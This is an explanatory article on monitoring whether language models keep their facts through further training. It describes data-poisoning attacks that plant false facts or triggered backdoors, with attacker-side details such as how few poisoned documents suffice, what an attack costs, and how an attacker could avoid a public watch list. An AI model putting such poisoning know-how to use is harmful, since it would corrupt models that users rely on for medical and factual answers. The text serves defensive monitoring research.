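# Monitoring factual integrity inside language models during updates: methods, limits and open questions

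## What an update can do to a model's facts, and what a monitor looks for

Monitoring factual integrity means checking whether a language model still gets right the facts it knew before as it is trained further. Developers keep training their models because a model's knowledge stops at the date of its last training text, and because customers want it to handle medicine, tax law or a company's own products. The new text may contain false statements, included by mistake or planted deliberately, and the training procedure treats them like any other text. Internal monitoring examines numbers inside the model as well as its answers, in the hope of detecting that its knowledge of a fact is weakening before it starts getting that fact wrong.

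### How a model stores a fact, and how training changes it

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might give 0.9 to "Paris", a tiny fraction to "Marseille", and spread the rest over thousands of others. To produce text, software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

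The calculation runs through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token in the prompt, called the token's hidden state. The next layer computes a new list for each token from its hidden state and those of the tokens before it. For the last word of the prompt, "is", the list at the bottom encodes little beyond the word itself. By the top layer, it contains enough for the model to give "Paris" a high score. The fact depends on the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. No entry in the model reads "France: Paris", so one has to run the model and take measurements to find out whether the fact has survived an update.

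Training sets a model's weights. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) divides it into pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next token of enormous amounts of web text, and post-training, which turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions. Each pre-training step adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable, without checking whether the text is true. If the text reads "The capital of France is Marseille", the step raises the probability of "Marseille" and lowers that of other tokens, since the probabilities must sum to one. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. One can ask the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 2,000 the same question about France and compare the probabilities.

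An update is any further training of an existing model. In continual pre-training, developers continue next-token prediction on a large body of new, ordinary text, such as a year of news and blogs in which a few pages wrongly name Marseille as the capital of France. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen dataset, such as several thousand questions and answers for a travel agency's assistant. A single wrong answer about France makes up a far larger share of this dataset than those few pages do of the news and blogs. Many fine-tuning runs keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

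### How much false text it takes

*Layer of Truth*, a workshop abstract, points out that developers' filters for training text mostly look for toxic or low-quality writing and rarely for factual errors, so a fluent false sentence about Marseille could pass. Putting such a sentence into the data on purpose is called poisoning, and it may not require much access. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for text that an attacker posts in public comment sections. Of about 180,000 crawled web pages, 3.4% contained comments. When real comments were replaced with planted ones in a simulation, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Together, these figures give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance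 of success. That rate is low, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents, which is 0.067%. The estimate may be too high, since some sites block automated posting in ways that the simulation could not detect.

The best-known result on how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The finished model wrote normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and then produced gibberish. For the largest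 model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. It trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this gave no protection. Similarly, when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a malfunction set off by a trigger phrase. Their result does not show that 250 documents can change a fact. A trigger phrase is rare by design, so almost nothing in the clean data counteracts it, whereas a false claim about the capital of France has to compete with every true sentence about Paris in the training data. Souly and colleagues also left open whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

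*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B, an open model, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The measured rate of belief was 0.08 with one document per fact. It rose to 0.28 with 100 documents per fact, but only to 0.32 with 500. Zhang and colleagues used more data, making poisoned dialogues 0.1% of a pre-training set of 100 billion tokens. Some of these dialogues asserted false comparisons, such as Texas being smaller than California. The false preferences persisted through post-training and needed no trigger, so any user asking about Texas could encounter them.

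The most cited case is medical. In the *Nature Medicine* article *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) altered The Pile, a widely used training dataset. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, had GPT-3.5 write plausible misinformation, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material with it before training models on the result. When they lowered the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the same proportion, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work,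 illustrates this kind of misinformation with a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia, hidden in a web page's invisible code.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would cost under $100 for 40,000 generated articles. That estimate assumes that the attacker must reach a fixed share of the data. If false facts behaved like the triggered gibberish, a fixed number of documents would be enough, and the attack would get relatively easier as datasets grow. Neither experiment establishes which rule applies to facts.

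Other evidence suggests that instruction tuning can remove much of a poison's effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted brand preferences, such as Boeing over Airbus, and tested them before and after instruction tuning on clean data. With poison at 0.001% of tokens, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning shrank that gap from 11.2 points to 2.3. A brand preference is less definite than a fact, and Zhang and colleagues did see false facts persist at a dose a hundred times higher. Still, a check straight after continual pre-training and a check on the finished assistant can give quite different results for the same poison.

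### What accuracy tests leave out

Testing the updated model on questions with known answers is the obvious safeguard, but it failed to detect the poisoning in the medical study. TechSpot quotes the researchers as finding the poisoned models "comparable to control models across all five medical benchmarks".

Limited coverage explains part of this. Even a large benchmark has only thousands of questions, far fewer than the number of facts in a model's training text. If an update changes the dose a model gives for one drug, and no question covers that dose, the change cannot affect the score.

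A model can lose facts in an update even if its average accuracy stays the same. If it answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after, it may have kept the same 800, or lost 60 and gained 60 others. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also notes that the number of lost answers can't be worked out from the two accuracy figures alone. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that gains should never offset losses, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count questions that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. They also subtract the losses expected from chance, since a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both times will appear to "lose" about a quarter of them. With that correction, they found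 low to moderate forgetting in general models that developers had turned into coding or mathematics specialists by continual pre-training. *CapTrack* (2026) found that gains and losses also cancel across whole groups of abilities. Models with almost no average change had often become substantially less robust or less consistent over a long conversation.

Counting question by question fixes the averaging problem. A more serious limitation is that the test records only whether each answer is right, not how strongly the model favours the right answer. The usual measure of this is the preference margin, the log-probability of the true answer minus that of a false one. It is positive when the model prefers the true answer and negative when it prefers the false one.

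Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that training can shrink a model's margin between a true and a false answer almost to zero without changing its sign. They trained pairs of models on text that was identical except that one version named the true capitals of certain countries and the other named false ones ("The capital of France is Berlin"). After 500 false statements per country, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. For those 15, the margin had dropped from 18.4 to 0.15 nats (natural-log units) per token, which means the true answer had gone from about a hundred million times as probable as the false one, per token, to about 1.16 times. For the other 18, the margin had fallen from 16.4 to −0.30. Both groups had moved by more than 16 nats and ended less than half a nat apart, but an accuracy test would pass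 the first group and fail the second.

A drop in a benchmark score can also mislead. In a separate experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Tian and Rizoiu found that training on false capitals lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, by 4.39 points. The same amount of training on true capitals lowered it nearly as much. The difference between the two models was 0.31 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Almost all of the loss came from the extra training, and the falsehoods had no detectable effect on the score. An operator could not have known this without a clean twin, which is a model given the same update with data known to be unpoisoned.

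### The operator's decision

The operator is whoever has to approve the update. This person has the old model and the new checkpoints, often while training is still running, and may also have the training data. A hospital that buys a fine-tuned model from a contractor, for example, may never see that data. The operator can release the new version, stop the update and keep the old version, or delay the release to investigate.

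Artsi and colleagues describe hospitals that already test every new checkpoint automatically for bias and dosage safety, run it silently next to the current model to compare their outputs, and release it gradually, reverting automatically to the old version if something goes wrong. Internal readings would add to these checks, which examine only outputs. The readings would have to be reliable enough to justify their use, because a false alarm delays a good update and takes up staff time, while a missed change can result in a doctor being shown a wrong dose. A reading also doesn't explain why a fact changed. If France moved its capital to Marseille, a margin that turned negative would mean the update had worked as intended.

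A monitor can use three kinds of signal. The first is the model's preference between a true and a false answer, which an operator can measure at each checkpoint, either at the output or at intermediate layers. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) measured this preference in Qwen2.5 models that were fed false facts. The second comes from truth probes, small classifiers trained on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, which an operator can apply before and after an update. The third is how far the hidden states move when the old and new models run the same prompts. Measuring this requires no list of facts, but without one it cannot show whether the model now gets any fact wrong.

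Researchers studying these signals often refer to a model's "beliefs". Churina and colleagues define a belief as a learned preference between competing factual alternatives, and they state that language models lack cognition in the human sense. By this definition, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if it gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Marseille" after the relevant prompt, whether or not it understands the claim or holds it sincerely.

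The definition is also narrow in practice. It defines a belief only relative to the two answers being compared, so a model can prefer Paris to Marseille and still give its highest probability to Lyon. A preference also may not determine how the model uses the fact, so some researchers apply stricter tests of how deep a belief goes. In Tian and Rizoiu's largest comparison, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. But in a guessing game that depended on the same facts, training on false facts raised the rate of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

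## Choosing the facts to watch and scoring the model's preference

An operator can measure a model's preference only on specific written questions, so monitoring starts with a watch list. This is a fixed set of questions to put to every checkpoint, each paired with a true answer and a false one. The operator then scores how strongly the model prefers the true answer. It is easy to make small mistakes in either step that produce false alarms or hide real changes.

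### Building the watch list

Most of the list should be facts that do not change and have one short, checkable answer, such as the capital of France. The name of the current prime minister is unsuitable because a correct update may change the answer. For this reason, *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses only time-invariant facts in its 2,000 questions on science, the arts, social science and sport. Churina and colleagues started from a published set of general-knowledge questions and dropped the vague and context-dependent ones.

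The operator should also confirm that the old model has learned each fact, because an update can't erase a fact the model never learned. This can remove many candidates. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of training models against facts they have already learned, began with 20 recent events from Wikipedia and kept the 12 for which the original model strongly preferred the true outcome. A smaller share of long-established facts should be removed, because they appear in far more training text.

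Each fact then needs a false alternative. Churina and colleagues had GPT-5 propose wrong answers, then checked by hand that they were credible but not trivially confusable with the correct ones. The pairs included cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal, insomnia and narcolepsy for the inability to sleep, and 79 and 78 for the atomic number of gold. An implausible alternative, such as "Tuesday" for the capital of France, would be useless because its probability would stay near zero even if the probability of "Paris" fell considerably.

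The rival should also resemble something an attacker might plant. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents asserting 24 false facts of varying plausibility, one at a time. These included invented news events, technical claims that sound right (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. When challenged, the model generally kept asserting the news events and technical claims but gave up the blatant falsehoods more easily. A competent attacker would probably avoid blatant claims, so the best rivals are wrong answers that a non-specialist would accept.

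Each fact should appear in several phrasings and formats. Churina and colleagues used ten. For the fact that hockey players hit a puck, these included a direct question, a paraphrase, a sentence to complete, a yes-or-no question, a multiple-choice question and a request for an answer in JSON. One item asked whether it was true or false that the object is a ball. The operator has to score "False" as the correct answer to that item, which is easy to get backwards in a list of thousands.

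The list should also include two more groups, each with its own label. The first is control facts, which no attacker would bother to change, such as the square root of 49. Any update moves margins somewhat, and the controls show how much they move without tampering. If margins fall as far on the controls as on the drug doses, the extra training is a likelier cause than tampering. The controls should resemble the watched facts in format and in how reliably the model gets them right, or the comparison means little. Controls take less compute than a clean twin because they need no second training run, but they cannot show how clean data would have changed the margins on the drug doses.

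The other group consists of facts that should change, such as office-holders, sports records and newly revised treatment guidelines. The operator records the old and new answers and expects the model's preference to switch to the new one. If it doesn't, the update has partly failed. *Knowingly Wrong* explains that these facts need separate treatment because a true correction and a planted falsehood both conflict with what the model learned earlier, and nothing inside the model marks either one as true. Since no score computed from the model can distinguish them, the operator has to label these facts in advance and keep the labels current.

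### The preference margin

For a prompt x with true answer y⁺ and false answer y⁻, Churina and colleagues define the preference margin as

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model continues the prompt with that answer. If an answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

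Suppose the old model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Marseille" 0.02. Paris is 30 times as probable, so the margin is ln 30, or 3.4. After an update, the model gives "Paris" 0.30 and "Marseille" 0.10. Paris is now 3 times as probable, so the margin is ln 3, or 1.1. The model still ranks Paris above Marseille, so an accuracy test would show no change. But the margin has fallen by 2.3, a tenfold drop in the odds of Paris against Marseille. A second drop of the same size would take the margin to −1.2, and the model would rank Marseille above Paris.

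One can also express the preference as the true answer's percentage share of the two answers' combined probability, which falls from 97% to 75% in the example. The share is easier to read than the logarithmic margin, but it hides early losses. If the margin fell from 18 to 9, the odds would shrink by a factor of about 8,000, but the share would round to 100% both times.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring methods across the checkpoints of 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. For models of that size, they preferred the probability of the correct answer to accuracy. With three larger models, accuracy became increasingly competitive. They judged a score by whether it rose steadily during training, was clearly distinguishable from chance and ranked models consistently. They did not test whether a score detects lost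 facts, so their result supports using probabilities for that purpose only indirectly.

The margin is a finer-grained measure than accuracy, but it is calculated from the model's output probabilities and does not directly measure what happens inside the model. An operator could calculate it for a model on someone else's servers, as long as the service returned the probability of any answer the operator chose.

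### What distorts the margin

Every extra token adds a negative number to an answer's log-probability, so the sum tends to favour short answers. Churina and colleagues write that summing makes answers of different lengths comparable, but Qian and colleagues and *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, correctly say that it does not. The error probably had little effect on Churina and colleagues' results, since few of their answers had more than one token.

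The common correction is to divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, but this can bias the comparison toward longer answers. Suppose a rival to "Paris" has four tokens, the first with a probability of 0.02 and the other three nearly certain once the first is in place. Its summed log-probability is −3.9, and its average is −1.0. If "Paris" is a single token with a probability of 0.60, its margin over the rival is 3.4 with sums but 0.5 with averages.

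Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the same answer gets after a neutral prompt, such as "Answer:". This removes the advantage of words to which the model assigns high probability whatever the question. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested a version of it on GPT-3 in *Surface Form Competition*. The best correction varies by task. With the largest model, this one raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging over tokens raised accuracy to 77.2%.

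Most of the length bias cancels when a monitor compares the old model with the new one. If a long answer lowers a pair's margin by 0.7 in the old model, it will lower it by about 0.7 in the new one, so the change in the margin is nearly unaffected. The bias matters more when the operator compares different facts, for example by applying one threshold to all of them. Choosing rivals with the same number of tokens as the true answer avoids most of the problem. The operator has to use either sums or averages throughout, because the two are on different scales. Tian and Rizoiu used averages for direct questions and sums for the yes-or-no questions in their guessing game, and they warn that the two sets of numbers can't be compared.

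The neutral prompt can also be used to correct for words that have become more likely in general. For example, an update that contains a lot of harmless travel writing about Marseille may raise the probability of the word "Marseille" after any prompt, including the one about the capital. Subtracting the neutral score would remove that general rise and leave whatever is specific to the question. This requires extra computation, so an operator might reserve it for facts whose margins have already dropped.

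**Synonyms.** A model divides its probability among all the ways of writing the same answer. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". Comparing checkpoints does not remove this problem, because the update may change which wording the model favors. If the new text always uses "the US" where the old text used "the United States", a margin based on the longer name will drop even if the model has lost no knowledge.

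The remedy is to list the acceptable spellings of each answer and add up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) also gives a check for when this is necessary. If the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two, synonyms cannot change which answer ranks first. Before the update in the example above, 0.38 of the probability lay outside Paris and Marseille and the gap was 0.58, so synonyms could not change the ranking. After the update, 0.60 lay outside and the gap was 0.20, so they could, and the operator should look at what else the model is now likely to write. Even when the ranking cannot change, synonyms can still change the size of the margin.

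Some tools save effort by comparing only the first token of each answer, but this can't distinguish answers that start with the same token. Churina and colleagues' list pairs 1918 with 1922 as the end of the First World War, and a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits would start both with "1". Churina and colleagues score the whole answer for their main results and use the first token only when they examine individual layers.

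First-token scores are especially unreliable for models trained to follow instructions. Such a model may open with "The capital of France is" or with a refusal, so the probability of "Paris" as its first word is a poor measure of its preference for that answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the models' written answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the two matched very poorly. The scores were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt than the written answers were.

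Scoring the whole answer does not fully solve this. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found responses that asserted the false capital even though the true one scored higher, but none that asserted the true capital when the false one scored higher. So in their experiments, a negative margin was good evidence of a problem, but a positive margin did not rule one out. It therefore makes sense to have the model write out its answers to at least a sample of the list.

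*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measured how often a model changes its answer when only the structure of the prompt changes, such as the order of the options. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, overall accuracy varied by less than 0.5%, but for more than half of the questions, at least two versions of the prompt produced different answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the share of such questions was around 20% for several models.

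Answers to watch-list questions should vary less across phrasings than answers to Med-HALT did. The models got fewer than a third of the Med-HALT questions right, so they were often guessing, whereas the operator has kept only facts that the old model knows. Ganesh and colleagues also count a question as unstable if any two versions disagree, so the measured instability grows with the number of versions tried. Even so, a flip in a single phrasing is weak evidence. The operator can average the margin over all phrasings and record how many of them agree. Using multiple prompts was one of the few choices that Qian and colleagues found consistently useful.

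Yes-or-no formats can introduce their own bias, because a model may lean towards "yes" or "true" regardless of the question. Tian and Rizoiu asked whether a capital was in one group of four cities, then whether it was in the other four, and subtracted one score from the other to cancel any constant lean towards "true". The same method works with a pair of questions such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is Marseille the capital of France?".

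The operator should settle all these choices before the update starts. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models using two reasonable-looking setups that differed in question format, normalisation and metric, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other. An operator who changes the setup during a training run will struggle to tell whether the model or the measurement has changed.

The margin's most serious weakness is that it can miss a false answer the operator isn't watching, and calculating it more accurately won't fix this. Suppose the operator compares Paris with Marseille, but the attacker plants Lyon. After the update, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "Marseille" 0.01 and "Lyon" 0.55. The margin is still 3.4 because Paris is still 30 times as probable as Marseille, even though the model's most probable answer is now Lyon.

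Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, and had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit ones. Of 36 answers from the trained versions of the model, 15 asserted arson arrests, but only seven of those gave the number 183. The others gave 133, 13 or 18. An operator who had chosen "183" as the rival answer would have missed eight of the 15 false accounts.

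In a follow-up, they varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but called the cases "arrests for arson" still led models to assert arson arrests in 58.3% of responses. Passages that used the correct legal wording never led models to assert this, even with the inflated number. So a watch list entry that covers only the number would miss a model that gives the right number but wrongly asserts arson arrests. A claim like this needs one entry for the number and another for what happened to those people.

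A longer list of rival answers partly solves this problem. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each relation has three phrasings and between 5 and 60 candidate answers, and the paper counts it as learned only if the true answer outscores every rival. An operator could use the same test and measure the margin against the rival that currently scores highest. Recording the probability of the true answer by itself also helps. In the Lyon example it fell from 0.60 to 0.30, and it would have fallen whatever the attacker had planted. But it also falls when the model only changes its style, for example by starting its answers with "The city of".

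### How much a watch list can cover

Even a perfect margin measures only the facts on the list. Suppose a model knows 10 million facts that someone might want to falsify, and the operator watches 10,000 of them. If an attacker picks one of the 10 million at random, the chance that it is on the list is 0.1%.

The operator's odds are better if the attacker changes many facts, because catching one is enough to know that something is wrong. With 100 random targets, the chance that the list misses all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 9.5%. This assumes that the monitor detects every change to a watched fact. If it detected half of them, the chance would be 4.9%.

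Watching more facts raises the chance of detection slowly. The operator would need to watch about 69,000 facts to have an even chance of catching at least one of 100 random targets, and about 295,000 to have a 95% chance. With a single random target, a 95% chance would require watching 9.5 million facts, which is nearly all of them.

The best argument for watch lists, though, is that attackers do not pick facts at random. Someone who poisons a medical model presumably wants to change something that matters, such as a dose, a drug interaction or the safety of a vaccine. Suppose that a hospital can name 50,000 such facts, that 80% of attacks would aim at one of them, and that it watches 10,000 of them. If an attack has a single target, the chance that the hospital is watching it is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, which is 160 times the chance with a random list of the same size. These inputs are invented,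 but the improvement is large enough to show that knowing what attackers want helps far more than a moderately longer list.

The weakness of a risk-based list is that an attacker can make the same one. If the operator publishes the list or builds it from a public benchmark, an attacker can avoid every fact on it. Keeping the list private and replacing part of it for each update would make this harder. Accidental errors in the data are not aimed at important facts, so the random calculation may be more accurate for them.

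### Whether a planted falsehood moves related facts

The calculation above also assumes that changing one fact leaves all others unchanged. If a false dose for one drug also altered the model's answers about similar drugs, the operator could detect the change without watching that dose. Several experiments suggest that changes do spread somewhat, but how far depends a lot on the fact and on the training text.

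Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) did the most detailed study of this, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, and trained models on one text at a time. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model was more likely to give "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The keyword spread mostly to prompts on the same theme, and much less to prompts about countries or jobs.

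They could also predict the spread before training. If the old model gave the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in its context, the word tended to leak into other answers, but above that level it hardly leaked. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it. The keyword in a false claim about a fact the model knows well would usually fall below that threshold. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of leak. After fine-tuning on a false statement that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago, the model also used 79 for how fast mammals run and how far they travel.

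In both cases, a word or a number spreads, but the claim itself does not. If someone plants the claim that Marseille is the capital of France, the questions to watch would be others whose answer is a city, with "Marseille" as the rival answer. Operators who have the training text could also use the threshold in reverse, searching the text for statements to which the old model assigns very low probability and adding those facts to the watch list. The search would also find genuine news, so someone would have to sort through the results.

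There is also evidence that errors spread between related topics. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, fine-tuned models on text containing false details about well-known companies and other subjects. When errors about Nvidia had risen by about 42 percentage points, errors about its competitor AMD had risen by about 15. The effect was much weaker around obscure topics, where errors about neighbouring topics rose by less than 7.5 points even when errors about the target had risen by about 65. They also found that obscure facts are easier to corrupt, so related facts are least useful for detecting errors in the facts that are most vulnerable.

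Slocum and colleagues found that planted claims can spread much further, to conclusions several steps away. After training on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), a model used the false temperature in code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimates of a bakery's maintenance budget. But they used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, written in many styles and describing a world in which the claim was true. They identify the documents' diversity as a key reason the claims spread. Claims planted by editing the model's weights directly did not spread this far. An attack that repeats one sentence many times may likewise change little beyond the answer to one question.

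Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, has found a similar pattern with distance. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on biology topics with more than 350,000 questions. All eight did the most damage close to the target and less as topics became less related. Removing a fact differs from replacing it with a false one, so this is only indirect evidence about poisoning.

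Damage from a planted false claim can stay close to that claim instead of spreading widely, as it did for the smallest model in Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game. After heavy training on false capitals, the model's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where the true and false capitals required different answers. On questions about the same countries where both capitals led to the same answer, accuracy rose slightly, from 73.1% to 76.2%.

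Spreading would greatly increase coverage if it were reliable, but related facts shift less than the target does, and their shifts may be too small to distinguish from ordinary drift. The evidence therefore does not support gains as large as those in the following estimate. Xu and colleagues attached an average of 7.8 related facts to each of their questions, so suppose that every planted falsehood visibly shifted eight related facts. With the same random list of 10,000 facts, the chance of catching a single target would rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 targets would rise from 9.5% to about 59%.

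If related facts change together, watching nine facts about the same drug is mostly redundant, and the operator will detect more by watching one fact about each of nine drugs. When the margin for one of these facts drops, the operator can test other facts about that drug to find out whether the change affected only that answer or the whole topic.

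## Reading the preference layer by layer

The preference margin compares two answers at the model's output. An operator who has the weights can make the same comparison at every earlier layer using a lens, which turns a layer's hidden state into scores over words, as if the model had to answer at that layer. The middle layers might show that the preference for the correct answer is weakening while the output still looks normal. Whether they do depends partly on the lens, and lenses are much less reliable in some layers than in others.

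### The logit lens

The simplest lens is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.) Churina and colleagues used it to follow their false facts through the layers of Qwen2.5. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the checkpoint and keep the hidden state of the last token, "is", at every layer.
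2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the numbers in the hidden state to the size that the output step works with.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix. The matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, so this gives one score per token.
4. Subtract the score for "Marseille" from the score for "Paris".

The result is the layer margin. For layer ℓ,

Δ(ℓ) = s(ℓ, true) − s(ℓ, false), with s(ℓ) = W · norm(h(ℓ))

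where h(ℓ) is the hidden state, W is the output matrix and s(ℓ) is the list of scores. At the top layer, the layer margin equals the ordinary preference margin if both answers are single tokens, because converting scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each. A model that prefers Paris by 3.4 at the output also has a top-layer margin of 3.4, so any new information has to come from the layers underneath.

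To compare two checkpoints, Churina and colleagues subtract the later margin from the earlier one:

D(ℓ) = Δ_early(ℓ) − Δ_late(ℓ)

A positive D means that the layer has moved towards the false answer, though the sign is easy to misread. If the margin at layer 20 falls from 2.0 to 0.5, D is 1.5. D is also 1.5 if the margin falls from 1.0 to −0.5, so the operator should keep both margins as well as the difference.

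These readings take very little compute. One run of the prompt produces the hidden states for every layer, and the margin needs only two rows of the output matrix. But the lens scores only the next token, so a layer margin can compare only the first token of each answer. If both answers start with the same token, the margin is zero at every layer. Churina and colleagues describe the normalisation in step 2 as optional, but an operator who applies it to one checkpoint and not to the next will see a change unrelated to the update.

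The lens can miss a fact that a layer encodes, because the layer margin measures the hidden state along only one direction out of thousands. The margin is the normalised hidden state multiplied by a single list of numbers, the row for "Paris" minus the row for "Marseille". If a layer encodes the fact along other directions, its margin can be zero or negative although the fact is intact.

### Why early layers mislead

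*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, points out that using the logit lens amounts to asking what the model would output if all the remaining layers contributed nothing. This is a fair approximation near the top of the model, where few layers remain and each one only adds an adjustment to the hidden state. It fails lower down because the later layers not only add information but also change how the hidden state represents it, so the early layers do not use the coordinates that the output matrix expects. Reading them with that matrix is like looking up a grid reference on a map with a different grid, which usually gives the wrong location.

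The article shows this on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gives continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The model must have identified the animal as a spider before it could arrive at "eight", but this shows up in the lens only near the end.

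Noise of this kind is easy to recognise in a list of words but harder to spot in a layer margin, which is a single number and can look sensible. In one of Churina and colleagues' examples, which asks for the fastest animal, the margin for "cheetah" over "tiger" is about +18 at layer 0, against +4.5 at the top of the same unpoisoned checkpoint. Layer 0 comes before any attention, the operation that brings in information from other tokens, so the hidden state there encodes only the last token of the prompt. The +18 must reflect how that token's numbers happen to line up with the rows for the two animals. It can't be a sign that the model has already activated the correct knowledge, as Churina and colleagues conclude.

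Comparing checkpoints removes some of this error. The poisoned checkpoint also starts at about +18, so D is close to zero at layer 0. But when D is not zero in an early layer, the operator still can't tell whether the fact has changed or only that layer's representation, so early-layer margins are best left out of an alarm.

### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction called the tuned lens. For each layer, it learns a matrix and a bias (a fixed list of numbers to add) that translate the hidden state before it reaches the output matrix. Training adjusts both so that the prediction from the translated state matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

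The tuned lens predicts the model's final output well, which is a drawback here. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared three lenses on Anthropic's Claude models. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way up the model, and "Mars" never ranked first. The lens had learned to predict the eventual answer from early clues. In the first third of the layers, its matrix had almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the bias, which is the same for every prompt. A margin from such a lens would largely duplicate the output margin in the middle layers and mostly reflect which words are common in the early ones.

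Gurnee and colleagues developed the third lens, the Jacobian lens, and published it in July 2026. It is based on how a small nudge to the hidden state at one layer changes the hidden state at the end. For a single prompt, a table of derivatives called a Jacobian describes this. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state for each unit of change in the j-th number at layer ℓ. The lens uses the average of many such tables:

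J(ℓ) = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here t is the position of the nudged token, and t′ is the same position or any later one. Averaging over many texts removes whatever is peculiar to one of them. Including later positions captures words that the model may say soon as well as the one it will say next. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by this average before the usual output step:

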